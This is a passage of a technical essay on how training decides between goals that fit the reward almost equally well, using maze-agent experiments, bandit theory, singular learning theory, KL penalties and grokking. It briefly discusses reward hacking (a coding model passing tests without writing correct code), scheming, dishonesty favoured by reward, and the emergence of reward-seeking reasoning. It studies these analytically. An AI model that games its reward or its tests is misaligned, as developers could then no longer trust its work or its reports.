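Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that this conclusion was too simple. The mouse sees a shrunken image of the maze, and the shrinking made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this flaw and trained more than a thousand mice in it. Each training run took 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours.

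Their first mouse also preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as did most of the next hundred, which differed only in the random seed. But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same mice preferred the green line. A general preference for colour over shape would not predict this, because the green line is no more yellow than the red one.

This seems to result from how computers store colour. An image consists of three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is full red plus full green. A mouse can therefore detect a yellow line from the red grid, the green grid or both. Against a black background, a mouse that uses only the red grid can't detect a green line but can still detect a yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the mice that went for the green line were mainly using the green grid.

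To check this, they trained another hundred mice on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The mice split roughly evenly, and many showed no strong preference. A mouse's choice between these lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The link is substantial but leaves room for other causes, and a few mice seem to have learned something about shape.

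So the tie that mattered was probably between two colour grids, which no one had listed as candidate goals. The backgrounds may also have affected the result. The mice treated red and green lines quite differently on patterned backgrounds, but the two cases looked much more alike on black ones. The patterns didn't add any reward for using either grid, but they may have made the line stand out more in one grid.

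### Equally good visual cues

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) deliberately created exact ties by training image classifiers on pictures of simple objects in which colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the right label perfectly. They then tested the networks on pictures that mixed the cues, such as an object with the colour of one class and the shape of another.

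Three quite different architectures, each trained from ten sets of starting weights, followed colour far more often than the other cues. In two of them, the networks followed colour nearly 100% of the time and agreed with the other cues only as often as chance would predict. When colour was uninformative, the networks followed size instead.

Scimeca and colleagues then measured how hard each cue was to learn by finding the smallest network that could label the training pictures by that cue alone with less than 1% error. Colour needed about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even 273,000 weights were not enough for orientation. The third architecture, a ResNet, relied on the cues in the same order. The counting and simplicity arguments about scheming concern why training so often favours easier or simpler solutions.

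They also tested how much the starting weights mattered by taking networks that already relied on shape, changing their weights by varying amounts and training them again. The networks kept using shape after small changes but drifted towards colour after larger ones. Networks that began with colour went back to it even after large changes. The starting weights can therefore decide a tie, but in this case a much wider range of them led to colour than to shape.

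In a similar test on photographs of faces, the candidate cues were age, gender and ethnicity. The networks classified new photographs like those in training almost perfectly, but none of the three cues fully explained how. The networks were apparently also using something the researchers had not labelled.

### The same training, run again

When the bias is weaker, repeating the same training can give different results. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the runs started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of a small final layer that picks the answer.

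Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples like those in training. McCoy and colleagues then tested the runs on sentence pairs where a common shortcut fails. The shortcut is to assume that the first sentence implies the second whenever it contains all of the second's words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On examples that swapped subject and object like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Some runs apparently relied entirely on the shortcut, while others had partly learned to use word order.

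This was not an exact tie, because two runs disagreed on an average of 6.9% of the ordinary examples, and a training signal could have detected those differences. McCoy and colleagues describe a clearer case from 2018, in which researchers trained six types of network 100 times each on artificial data that fitted two rules equally well. Some types chose the same rule in every run. Other types strongly favoured one rule in some runs and the second rule in other runs. Whether bias or chance decides a tie can therefore depend on the architecture.

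*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that, among the 100 versions of BERT, the runs that used word order and those that used the shortcut lay in separate *basins* rather than at different points along one path of learning. A basin is a region of possible weights with low loss, surrounded by weights with higher loss. Once random events have put a run in one basin, more training of the same kind may well leave it there.

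Chance can also produce rare results that a few repeats would miss. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 mice to reach a white line and found only one that navigated well but strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one run in 500 produces such a mouse, ten runs have a 98% chance of producing none, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one requires about 1,500 runs. They consider experiments on this scale infeasible for the most advanced AI models. Developers who train such a model once can see which goal it seems to have, but not how often the same procedure would produce a different one.

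### Does "inductive bias" explain anything?

In an exact tie, both goals fit the training signal equally well, so whatever consistently favours one of them counts as inductive bias. The claim that inductive bias made the mouse choose the corner is therefore almost true by definition. It helps us know where to look for a cause, but it wouldn't have helped anyone predict the mouse's choice.

The research on colour shows how easily people can mistake a label such as "a bias towards colour" for an explanation. That label fitted the first mouse well but failed to predict what happened with a green line. The account based on colour grids does better because it specifies a mechanism and implies that a mouse's choices in different tests should be related.

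Scimeca and colleagues go further by measuring the difficulty of each cue separately from the networks' preferences. The measurement is not entirely independent of those preferences, because it used small versions of one of the architectures they were studying. The result may partly show that this architecture prefers cues that are easy for it to learn. But the other two architectures also preferred colour, which suggests that the measurement reflects something about the cues themselves.

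Brown and Young run a stricter test by predicting the preferences of agents they did not use to build their model. The model represents an agent's preferences with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them. It uses the same 57 fixed settings for all 298 agents, including how strongly each colour and shape affects learning. When they based these settings only on agents that had one stage of training, the model predicted the choices of agents with two stages better than any alternative they tried. In these experiments, researchers can measure inductive bias in some agents and use it to predict the behaviour of others.

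However, the model covers only small networks in simple mazes, and its predictions are imperfect. It also needed data on how other agents chose between objects in new situations. Nothing comparable exists for tied goals in a large language model, where the candidate goals are often unclear. Even a perfect account of the bias might give only probabilities. If training produces each of two goals in half of all runs, someone who knew everything about the procedure except its random draws would still have only a 50% chance of predicting the next run's goal.

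## Small loss gaps and the noise that can hide them

When two goals are not tied, the gap between them depends on how often they call for different behaviour and how much that matters when they do. Call one complete attempt at a task an *episode*. Let *q* be the probability that an episode is a distinguishing case, and let *c* be the average reward that the lower-scoring goal loses in such an episode. The two goals earn the same in every other episode, so the loss gap is

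*D* = *q* × *c*

In the earlier example of displaced cheese, *q* is one in ten thousand and *c* is about 1, so *D* is about 0.0001. A model whose loss is 0.0001 higher on every task has the same gap, with *q* = 1.

Because *c* is an average, gains and losses can offset each other. Suppose one coding model tries to write correct code and another only tries to pass the tests. In 3% of tasks, a hidden test catches the second model's shortcut and it loses a point. In another 2%, a faulty test rejects correct code and the first model loses a point. The models' scores differ in 5% of tasks, and on those tasks the second model loses an average of 0.2 points more than the first. The gap is therefore 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 in favour of correct code.

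### Noise, short training and faulty grading

Noise in training has several sources. Each update uses a small random batch of episodes, a *minibatch*, which may contain more distinguishing cases than usual or none. The policy picks its actions at random, so the better goal can score worse for a while by chance. The grader may also make random mistakes. If a pass-or-fail grader flips a share *e* of its verdicts at random, a true pass rate of *p* becomes *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*, so all differences between pass rates are multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. With one verdict in ten flipped, a gap of 0.01 becomes 0.008, but the same goal still scores higher.

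Systematic grading errors can reverse the gap. If faulty tests affect 4% of the coding tasks instead of 2%, the gap becomes 0.01 in favour of the goal of merely passing the tests. Longer training averages out random errors, but with systematic errors it would favour the wrong goal more reliably.

Even without noise, training can be too short to separate two policies with a small loss gap. Under the replicator equation from the previous section, the ratio between two policies' shares grows as e^(*Dt*), where *t* is training time. Two policies that start with equal shares reach a ratio of 2 to 1 after ln 2/*D* units of time, which is about 69 units for a gap of 0.01 and 6,900 for a gap of 0.0001.

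In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use a standard decomposition to separate these problems. It divides a trained model's shortfall into error from a network that cannot represent the best solution (*approximation error*), from training data that are only a sample (*estimation error*), and from training that stops before it finds the best fit to that sample (*optimization error*). They treat a badly chosen objective as a separate problem. They also point out that a limited sample changes the objective that training actually optimizes, as when a fixed collection of mazes happens to contain no displaced cheese.

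### How many episodes it takes to detect a gap

A simple calculation shows how much data a small gap needs. Suppose the reward in one episode has a standard deviation of *s*, a measure of how widely it varies around its average. The average over *n* independent episodes then has a typical error of *s*/√*n*, called the *standard error*. The gap equals one standard error when

*D* = *s*/√*n*, or *n* = (*s*/*D*)²

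For rewards between 0 and 1, *s* is at most 0.5. At that maximum, a gap of 0.01 needs 2,500 episodes and a gap of 0.0001 needs 25 million. The random grading mistakes described above, which shrink a gap of 0.01 to 0.008, would raise the number of episodes needed for that gap from 2,500 to about 3,900.

These figures are illustrative, and they generously assume that the episodes are independent, both policies stay fixed, and the observer already knows one policy's average reward exactly. An observer who had to estimate both averages from separate episodes would need twice as many episodes for each policy. A gap of one standard error is also weak evidence. With normally distributed errors, the observed difference would have the correct sign about 84% of the time. Raising this to about 98% requires a gap of two standard errors, and therefore four times as many episodes.

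### Rare large costs and frequent small ones

How hard a difference is to learn depends on the average gap, but also on where the gap comes from and whether the learner can isolate those cases. The figure of 25 million assumes that the learner pools all its episodes. If the whole gap of 0.0001 comes from one maze in ten thousand, and the learner can recognize those mazes and treat them separately, it needs far fewer. Within those mazes, the difference in reward is 1 and the standard deviation is still at most 0.5, so the formula gives (0.5/1)² = 0.25 distinguishing cases. At one case per ten thousand episodes, that takes 0.25/0.0001 = 2,500 episodes.

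In general, a learner that can separate the cases needs about (*s*/*c*)²/*q* episodes, and one that can't needs about (*s*/*c*)²/*q*². The second number is larger by a factor of 1/*q*, which is ten thousand here.

The figure of 2,500 is too optimistic. A run of 2,500 mazes contains an average of only 0.25 cases of displaced cheese, and has about a 78% chance of containing none. It takes about 30,000 mazes to have a 95% chance of at least one case, which is still roughly 800 times fewer than 25 million.

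Treating the cases separately is also hard for a neural network. The input has to distinguish them, as the position of the cheese does. Updates from the other 9,999 mazes must not undo what the network learns from the unusual one. The network also has to try the better behaviour during training. If a corner-running mouse goes for displaced cheese only once in a hundred opportunities, it is rewarded for doing so about once in a million mazes. These obstacles may help explain why standard training in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes needed a far larger share of distinguishing cases.

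If extra loss is spread evenly over all episodes, there is no special kind of episode to recognize. When all of a model's answers are worse by 0.0001, for example, only the average can reveal the difference.

### When the learning rate is too large for the gap

An observer can sample both policies equally, but a system in training collects its own data, and it tries a policy less often as that policy loses ground. Researchers study this problem in its simplest form with the *multi-armed bandit*, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a random reward whose average depends on the option. The options can stand for the fixed policies in the mixture described earlier, but the updates now contain noise. If the learner picks option *A* and receives reward *r*, policy gradient changes the logit θ_k of every option *k* to

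θ_k + η(1[*k* = *A*] − *p*_k)*r*

where *p*_k is the current probability of picking *k*, and 1[*k* = *A*] is 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The *learning rate* η sets the size of the step.

Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for bandits?*, analyze two options with rewards between −1 and 1 and average rewards that differ by *D*. If *p* is the probability of picking the better option, the odds against it are *x* = (1 − *p*)/*p*. They show that the average value of *x* after the next step is at most

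*x* − 2η(1 − *p*)²(*D* − η*C*_η)

where *C*_η is close to 1 when η is small. The gap *D* pushes the odds against the better option down. Noise pushes their average up, because the odds depend exponentially on the logits. If equally likely moves in a logit would double or halve the odds, for instance, the average result is 1.25 times the starting odds. When η is below roughly *D*, the effect of the gap is stronger.

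This threshold has a large effect on the *regret*, the total reward lost by not always picking the better option. Baudry and colleagues prove that below the threshold, the average regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps *T*. Above it, on some problems, regret grows at least roughly as fast as *T*^(1 − *D*/η), which is the square root of *T* when the learning rate is twice the gap and *T*^0.8 when it is five times the gap.

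They also ran simulations with a gap of 0.1, using 10,000 runs for each learning rate. The table gives the percentage of runs that lost more reward than a learner that always chose between the options with equal probability.

| Learning rate | After 5,000 steps | After 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (half the gap) | 0.7% | 0.06% |
| 0.1 (equal to the gap) | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 (twice the gap) | 7.6% | 3.6% |
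| 0.5 (five times the gap) | 19.9% | 15.5% |

The number of episodes alone would not predict these failures. Someone who tried each option 10,000 times would measure a gap of about seven standard errors and would almost never pick the wrong one. But the learner with the highest learning rate failed in nearly one run in six after the same total number of trials. A few unlucky rewards early in training can lead the learner to choose the better option only rarely, so it gathers little evidence that could correct the mistake. Quadrupling the length of training cut failures more than tenfold at the lowest learning rate but by less than a quarter at the highest.

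Developers can reduce this risk by averaging each update over a batch of *B* episodes, which divides the variance of the noise by *B*. By the same reasoning, the threshold rises to about *BD*, as long as the steps stay small. With batches of 1,000, a gap of 0.0001 would put the threshold at a learning rate of about 0.1.

A learner that doesn't know the gap can choose its learning rate from the length of the run. Baudry and colleagues suggest √(log *T*/*T*) for two options, which is about 0.0037 for a million steps. At that rate, their logarithmic guarantee covers gaps above roughly 0.0075. Covering a gap half that size would require a run a little over four times as long, so the required length grows roughly as 1/*D*², much as the episode count does.

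### A close contest among many worse options

A small gap can be harder to learn when there are more than two options. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) uses a continuous-time approximation of policy gradient to study two nearly equal options among many much worse ones. As the worse options lose probability, the two good ones gain it, and whichever is ahead gains faster, so a small random lead grows. The same thing happens between exactly tied policies while training removes a failing one.

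Lattimore's informal calculation shows when a small gap can overcome this effect. Let *u* measure progress in removing the bad options. While the contest is still close, the better option's lead in logits has an average of about 2*D*(e^(*u*/2) − 1) and a variance of about η(e^*u* − 1). After a while, both the average and the standard deviation grow in proportion to e^(*u*/2), so their ratio settles near

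2*D*/√η

Waiting longer doesn't improve this ratio. With a gap of 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.01, the ratio is 0.002, which would put the better option ahead only about 50.1% of the time. Raising the ratio to 2 would take a learning rate of *D*², or one hundred-millionth. At ordinary learning rates, this gap would behave almost exactly like a tie.

Lattimore proves formally that, with enough bad options and a learning rate well above *D*² but not too large, the better option has at least a fixed chance of staying behind for the whole run. In simulations of the ordinary step-by-step algorithm with a gap of 0.002, some runs also settled on the wrong option. Simulations with only one bad option suggested that the effect depends on having more than one. Lattimore's *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) proves that the step-by-step algorithm keeps regret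 low if the learning rate is below about *D*² divided by the largest gap and by a logarithmic factor.

A later theorem seems to allow much larger steps, because its limit on the learning rate is proportional to *D* rather than *D*². *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jia and Ouyang, 2026) uses the same continuous-time model and proves that regret grows only logarithmically when the learning rate is below 2*D*/(*dv*), where *d* is the number of options and *v* is the variance of the rewards.

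The two results are compatible because the newer bound also contains a constant that grows exponentially with the number of options. In an example with ten options and a reward variance of 1, one option is 0.01 worse than the best and the other eight are worse by 1. At half the permitted learning rate, the constant exceeds 10²⁴. A learner can lose at most one point per step in this example, so the bound gives no useful limit for any realistic run. The actual loss could be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

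In these simple problems, even a tiny gap determines the outcome if training continues forever. *Small steps no more* (2025), by Mei, Dai and colleagues, proves that the probability of picking the best option approaches 1 at any constant learning rate. The proof assumes that no two options have the same average reward, so it does not cover exact ties. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result, under certain conditions, to options that share parameters in a simple linear way. That setting is closer to a neural network, but a network can change its policies as well as choose among them, and no developer can train one forever. The bandit results are better evidence about how a small gap can fail to determine the outcome than about which learning rate a large model needs.

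### Can noise define slack?

Carlsmith introduces the idea of slack because several arguments about scheming appeal to differences in reward that may be quite small. For example, a model trained to help with science might develop a general curiosity that sometimes leads it away from the most helpful action. Training with little slack would probably remove this tendency, but training with more slack might not. As the gold coin example showed, even low slack doesn't help when two goals tie exactly.

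Carlsmith says he has no great way to make the idea of slack much more precise, and that it may be misleading. One natural definition of slack is the largest loss gap that noise can hide. By the earlier formula, that is about *s*/√*n*, or 0.0005 for a million episodes with a standard deviation of 0.5.

Under this definition, slack falls as training gets longer, which Carlsmith thinks plausible. A gap of zero stays hidden however long training lasts, as it should in an exact tie. The definition may also help explain Carlsmith's tentative impression that pretraining has less slack than reinforcement learning. A model learning to predict text gets a loss for every word and is shown the right answer, whereas reinforcement learning may give one reward for a long series of randomly chosen actions.

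But no single threshold separates the gaps that training will resolve from those it won't. Two gaps of 0.0001 can take very different amounts of data to detect, depending on whether the extra loss is concentrated in recognizable cases. In the two-option simulations, the failure rate ranged from 0.06% to 15.5% depending on the learning rate, even though the gap, the rewards and the number of steps stayed the same. Comparing the gap with the learning rate works better for two options, but Lattimore's result shows that the right comparison changes when there are many options. Even a run without noise can stop too early.

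Slack is more accurately defined relative to a particular pair of goals and training procedure. Of the runs that end with either goal, it is the share that end with the lower-reward one. In the simulations, this would be close to the percentage of failed runs. The measure also counts runs in which inductive bias outweighs the gap, so a high value does not by itself show that noise was responsible. Developers who train a large model only once would have to estimate its slack from smaller systems.

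Carlsmith leans towards preferring less slack, because it gives more confidence about what kind of model training will produce. Less slack clearly helps when the intended goal earns more reward, but when systematic grading errors favour another goal, it makes that goal more likely. Some people hope that slack would let a model stay honest even though the reward sometimes favours dishonesty. Carlsmith suspects this is wishful thinking, since a model that departs from the highest-reward behaviour won't necessarily be more honest. An inductive bias towards honesty could make it so, but the bias would have to be strong enough to outweigh the reward gap.

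## Small loss gaps against a built-in preference for the other goal

More training tends to average out noise, but it may not weaken an inductive bias at all. If the bias only makes one goal more likely at the start of training, a steady loss gap favoring the other goal can eventually overcome it, but a bias that acts at every update can persist however long training continues.

Weight decay acts at every update. In the earlier example, it penalized one network by 0.002 more than another. Suppose the more heavily penalized network seeks the cheese, the other seeks the corner, and the cheese-seeker's loss on the data is lower by 0.0001. The cheese-seeker's total loss is still 0.0019 higher. A thousand times as much data of the same kind would make the measurement of the 0.0001 gap more precise but would not widen the gap.

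### Starting odds and accumulating evidence

Bayes' rule is the most favourable case for the better goal, because the prior counts only once. Let *D* be the amount by which goal *A*'s average loss per sample is lower than goal *B*'s. If the loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of a probability, then *D* is also the average evidence for *A* in each sample. After *n* samples, the log odds are on average

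ln [P(*A*) / P(*B*)] + *nD*

*D* is measured in *nats*, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. If the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 against *A*, the first term is about −6.9. With a gap of 0.0001 nats, the odds become even after 6.9/0.0001, or about 69,000 samples. Prior odds of a million to one would only double that, to about 138,000.

These numbers look small beside the 25 million episodes that the earlier formula gave for a reward gap of 0.0001, because each observation here is less noisy. If one model gives a fair coin a 0.5 probability of heads and a rival gives it 0.507, the gap between them is about 0.0001 nats. A single toss moves the log odds between them by only about 0.014 in either direction, whereas a single reward could be half a point away from its average. Because some noise remains, the better model would have overtaken its rival in only about half of all runs after 69,000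 tosses, and it would take roughly 190,000 tosses to raise that to 98%.

The calculation assumes that the samples are independent, that the two candidates stay fixed, and that the learner gives every sample its full weight. The last assumption probably fails for a neural network. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) models a network's choice between strategies as Bayesian updating with a prior against complex strategies, but assumes that the network's loss falls as a power law, so evidence builds up more slowly than the number of samples. If evidence grew as *n*^0.8, for example, the required number of samples would rise from 69,000 to about 1.1 million.

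### When simpler solutions take up more room

Many settings of a neural network's weights produce policies that pursue the same goal, some slightly better than others, and the prior is spread over all of these settings. *Singular learning theory*, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, describes what happens to such a region of weights as data accumulate.

After *n* samples, the weights that remain plausible are roughly those with a loss within 1/*n* of the best in their region. The volume of that set shrinks roughly as *n*^(−λ), where λ is the *local learning coefficient*. A solution with a low λ sits in a broad basin, where many small changes to the weights hardly matter, so the theory counts it as simple. Combining the volume with the fit to the data gives the region's *free energy*, minus the logarithm of its total plausibility:

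*F* ≈ *nL* + λ ln *n*

where *L* is the loss at the best point. Lower free energy means higher posterior probability.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply this to a simple, misaligned solution and a complex, aligned one whose loss is lower by *D*. If the learning coefficients differ by Δλ, the simple solution is more probable as long as

*n* / ln *n* < Δλ / *D*

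With a gap of 0.0001, the switch comes at about 117,000 samples if Δλ is 1 and about 1.4 million if Δλ is 10. The data eventually outweigh the advantage of simplicity because *nD* grows faster than ln *n*. But simplicity multiplies the odds in favor of the simpler goal by *n*^Δλ, so it behaves like a prior that gets stronger as training goes on.

This changes the earlier account of exact ties. Two fixed policies that always act alike keep the same odds however much data there is. But if each goal is a region of weights, more data rule out slightly faulty versions of both goals, including a larger fraction of the region with the higher λ. Between a thousand samples and a million, a Δλ of 1 would move the odds towards the simpler goal by a factor of a thousand, even though the best versions of the two goals fit every sample equally well.

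Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the formula to reinforcement learning by replacing loss with *regret*, the shortfall from the best attainable return. They tested its predictions on a simulated mouse in an open grid of 11 by 11 cells. In one set of runs, the cheese appeared in a random cell in 60% of episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. The mouse first learned to move up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It then learned to head for the top-left corner, collecting the cheese when it lay on the way, and only later to go straight to the cheese. The mouse kept each of the first two policies for a long time before changing abruptly to the next.

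Across 25 such runs, the estimates of λ for these three stages averaged about 28, 126 and 329, so complexity rose as regret fell. Stopping training in the second stage would have produced an agent that runs to the corner, even though the reward favoured cheese throughout.

If the formula applied exactly, the difference of about 203 between the last two stages would make the corner-runner persist for about 35 million episodes despite a loss gap of 0.0001. I would not rely much on that estimate of its duration.

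The estimates varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 47 and 85. The formula also requires a conversion rate between reward and log-probability, which isn't an issue for cross-entropy because it is already measured in log-probability. Doubling every reward would roughly halve the required number of episodes.

A larger uncertainty is whether gradient descent resembles Bayesian inference at all. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent may not find the most probable weights, and Elliott and colleagues leave the exact relationship open. Their theorem also requires that no attempt can earn more than the best expected return from its starting position, which rules out many environments with random outcomes. The experiment supports the predicted order of the stages better than any particular switching time.

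### A penalty for leaving the reference

In the Bayesian models, the better goal always prevails eventually, but it may not under a common method of training language models. In this method, developers reward good responses but penalize the model for moving away from a *reference*, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the usual reason for the penalty, which is that without it, a model can collapse onto a few responses that exploit errors in the reward.

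Suppose the model is a mixture of fixed policies with shares *w*_i and average rewards *r*_i, and the reference has shares ρ_i. Training maximizes

Σ_i *w*_i *r*_i − β Σ_i *w*_i ln(*w*_i / ρ_i)

The second sum is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far the shares have moved from the reference, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution by setting the derivative for each option to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. For the mixture this gives

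*w*_i = ρ_i exp(*r*_i / β) / *Z*

where *Z* makes the shares add up to 1. Dividing one share by another removes *Z*, so the odds between two policies are their reference odds multiplied by exp(*D*/β). For a gap of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.05, that factor is e^0.2, or about 1.22. Odds of 1,000 to 1 against the better policy become 819 to 1 and stay there, however long training runs.

The formula has the same shape as Bayes' rule, with 1/β in place of *n*. A penalty of 0.05 therefore shifts the odds as much as 20 samples would under Bayes' rule. To bring odds of 1,000 to 1 to even, developers would have to widen the loss gap to about 0.35 or cut the penalty to about 0.0014. In an exact tie the factor is 1 at any penalty strength, so the odds stay the same as in the reference.

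As long as β is above zero, no policy that starts with a positive share disappears. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents this as a protection against collapse, but it also keeps a bad goal from disappearing. A policy that the reference never uses can't gain any share, however much reward it would get.

The direction in which the penalty measures distance also matters. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyzes the forward KL divergence, which weights the logarithms by the reference shares instead of the current ones. In the example above, this version moves the odds by a factor of 1.25, close to the usual version's 1.22. But to give the better policy a 99% share, the gap must be about 100 times the penalty, compared with 11.5 times under the usual version.

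All of this assumes that training reaches the optimum and that the reference stays fixed. If developers replaced the reference with the current model each time training converged, every round would multiply the odds by another 1.22, and 35 rounds would overturn odds of 1,000 to 1.

It also assumes that the penalty applies to the shares themselves. In practice it applies to the model's responses, which is equivalent only if every response can be traced to the policy that produced it. Suppose the policies respond identically except in one case in a hundred, where the better one earns a full extra point. The average gap is still 0.01, but changing the shares now incurs no penalty in the other 99 cases. The reward and the penalty both shrink by a factor of 100, which cancels, so the odds are multiplied by exp(1/0.05), or nearly 500 million. A penalty that would limit the effect of a small gap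 spread over every response may do almost nothing when the same gap is concentrated in a few.

### Grokking and the cost of memorizing

Researchers had already studied a contest of this kind in *grokking*, which Power and colleagues described in 2021. A network learns its training examples perfectly but fails on new ones. After much more training on the same data, it begins to get the new ones right too. Its training answers were already correct, so it wasn't obvious what was driving the change.

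Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute grokking to weight decay. They suppose that the network contains two *circuits*, or internal mechanisms, that both fit the training data. One memorizes the examples and the other computes a general rule. Cross-entropy loss falls as the network becomes more confident in the correct answers, which requires larger weights, while weight decay pushes the weights down. A circuit is more *efficient* if it reaches the same confidence with smaller weights. The memorizing circuit forms quickly, but if the general one is more efficient, training can keep lowering the total loss by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorizing one.

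They built a small simulation with two fixed lookup tables to test whether these ingredients were enough to produce grokking. When the general table was more efficient but slower to learn, its delayed growth reproduced grokking. When the general table was less efficient, it never grew. When both tables were equally fast to learn, performance on new examples improved without delay.

In the theory, the number of training examples also matters. A general rule takes the same squared weight however many examples it covers, while memorizing takes more for each additional example. Suppose, for illustration, that the rule takes 500 units of squared weight and memorizing takes one unit per example. Memorizing then takes less squared weight below 500 examples, and the rule takes less above 500. Stronger weight decay multiplies both penalties by the same factor, so the threshold doesn't change.

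Varma and colleagues predicted from this that a network which had already learned the rule would go back to memorizing if they continued training it on a small enough subset of the data. They observed this and called it *ungrokking*. Near the threshold, they also found networks whose accuracy on new examples improved late but only partly, in one case to 83%.

Ungrokking is good evidence that the preference acts throughout training, because a bias that only set the starting point could not pull a network away from a rule it had already learned. More data works differently here than under Bayes' rule. Extra examples increase the weight norm the memorizing circuit needs, but they don't reveal an error in it, because it can memorize each of them.

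But neither weight decay nor simplicity always favours the general rule. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe an experiment by Carroll and colleagues (2025) in which networks built like language models learned to fit lines to examples in their input. They approached a general solution first, then moved to a memorizing one with a lower loss and a higher estimated complexity. Training eventually left the simpler, general solution for a better fit, whereas in grokking the general circuit was slower to learn but more efficient.

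### A better goal that starts out rare

A goal can also be at a disadvantage because the model rarely acts on it. In the mixture model described earlier, the better goal still dominates eventually, but how long this takes depends heavily on the update rule.

Take two policies, the better one with a share *w* and a lead in reward of *D*. Under replicator dynamics, the log odds in its favour grow at the constant rate *D*, as they do under Bayes' rule. Under ordinary softmax policy gradient, they grow at the rate

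2*w*(1 − *w*)*D*

which is tiny when *w* is tiny. If *w* starts at one in a million and *D* is 0.01, replicator dynamics bring the two policies level after ln(1,000,000)/0.01, or about 1,400 units of training time. For policy gradient, adding up the time spent at each share gives approximately 1/(2*Dw*₀), where *w*₀ is the starting share. That comes to 50 million units. At a learning rate of 0.01, each unit takes 100 updates.

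Almost no change is visible for nearly all of that time. The better policy takes 25 million units to go from one in a million to two in a million, and it is still below one in a thousand when 99.9% of the time has passed. Once it reaches an even split, it takes another 5,400 units to reach 99%. Someone who watched the first 49 million units would reasonably conclude that training had settled on the worse policy.

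The next table puts the models side by side, starting each time from odds of 1,000 to 1 against the better goal.

| Model | Even odds with a gap of 0.01 | Even odds with a gap of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 690 samples | 69,000 samples |
| Replicator dynamics | 690 units of time | 69,000 units of time |
| Softmax policy gradient | 51,000 units of time | 5.1 million units of time |
| Reward with a penalty of 0.05 on the shares | Never (819 to 1) | Never (998 to 1) |

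The slow start comes from the factor *w* in the policy-gradient update, and a different algorithm can remove that factor. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) derives an update for neural networks that multiplies each option's probability by the exponential of its value and then rescales. With a gap of 0.01, each step of size one multiplies the better option's odds by e^0.01. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a software framework for learning in games, lists not weighting updates by the policy as a practical benefit of this method.

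These times assume fixed policies and exact average updates. In a real run with batches of 1,000 responses, a policy with a share of one in a million would be sampled in only about one batch in a thousand. The result is therefore very sensitive to what happened before reinforcement learning. Raising the starting share tenfold cuts the policy-gradient time to a tenth, but shortens the replicator-dynamics time of 1,400 units by only 230.

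### Reward-seeking when the gap can close

So far the gap has stayed fixed while the shares changed. In real training, the worse approach can also improve. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay, uses a toy model of this possibility to study when training would produce a reward-seeker. It defines one as a model that habitually reasons about how to get reward, whether for its own sake or as a means to something else, and then acts on that reasoning. The author reports that such reasoning has emerged without anyone scripting it, but asks whether to expect it more generally.

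In each training environment, the model reasons about reward with probability *p*. It earns an average of *x* when it does and *y* when it doesn't, so its expected reward is

*px* + (1 − *p*)*y*

The difference *x* − *y* is the *skill gap*. Training raises *p* when the skill gap is positive, but it also raises *x* and *y*. Each approach improves faster the higher its *learnability* and the more often the model uses it, and both can eventually reach a perfect score. If reward-seeking starts out rare, the model almost always practices the other approach, which the essay calls *local skill*, and the gap may close before *p* has risen much.

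A simplified calculation, not from the essay, shows how this race can go either way. Suppose the odds follow replicator dynamics and start at 1,000 to 1 against reward-seeking, with a skill gap of 0.2. If the gap shrinks by about 1% per unit of time, the log odds rise by a total of 0.2/0.01 = 20, far more than the 6.9 needed to reach even odds. If it shrinks by about 5%, they rise by only 4, and the odds stop at about 18 to 1 against. Once the gap has closed, the two approaches perform equally well, and further training no longer favors either one. The finished model can therefore show no sign of the gap, whether or not the gap decided the outcome.

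Reward-seeking can succeed in a single environment either by starting with an advantage that local skill develops too slowly to erase, or by starting level with local skill and improving faster.

With many environments, *transfer* also matters. If reasoning about the grader helps in one environment, the model may do it more often and more skilfully in others. Local skill might not carry over, since a trick for one game may be useless in the next. The essay shows that when all environments are alike, adding more has the same effect as raising the learnabilities in a single environment. If reward-seeking transfers well and local skill barely does, greater variety favours reward-seeking.

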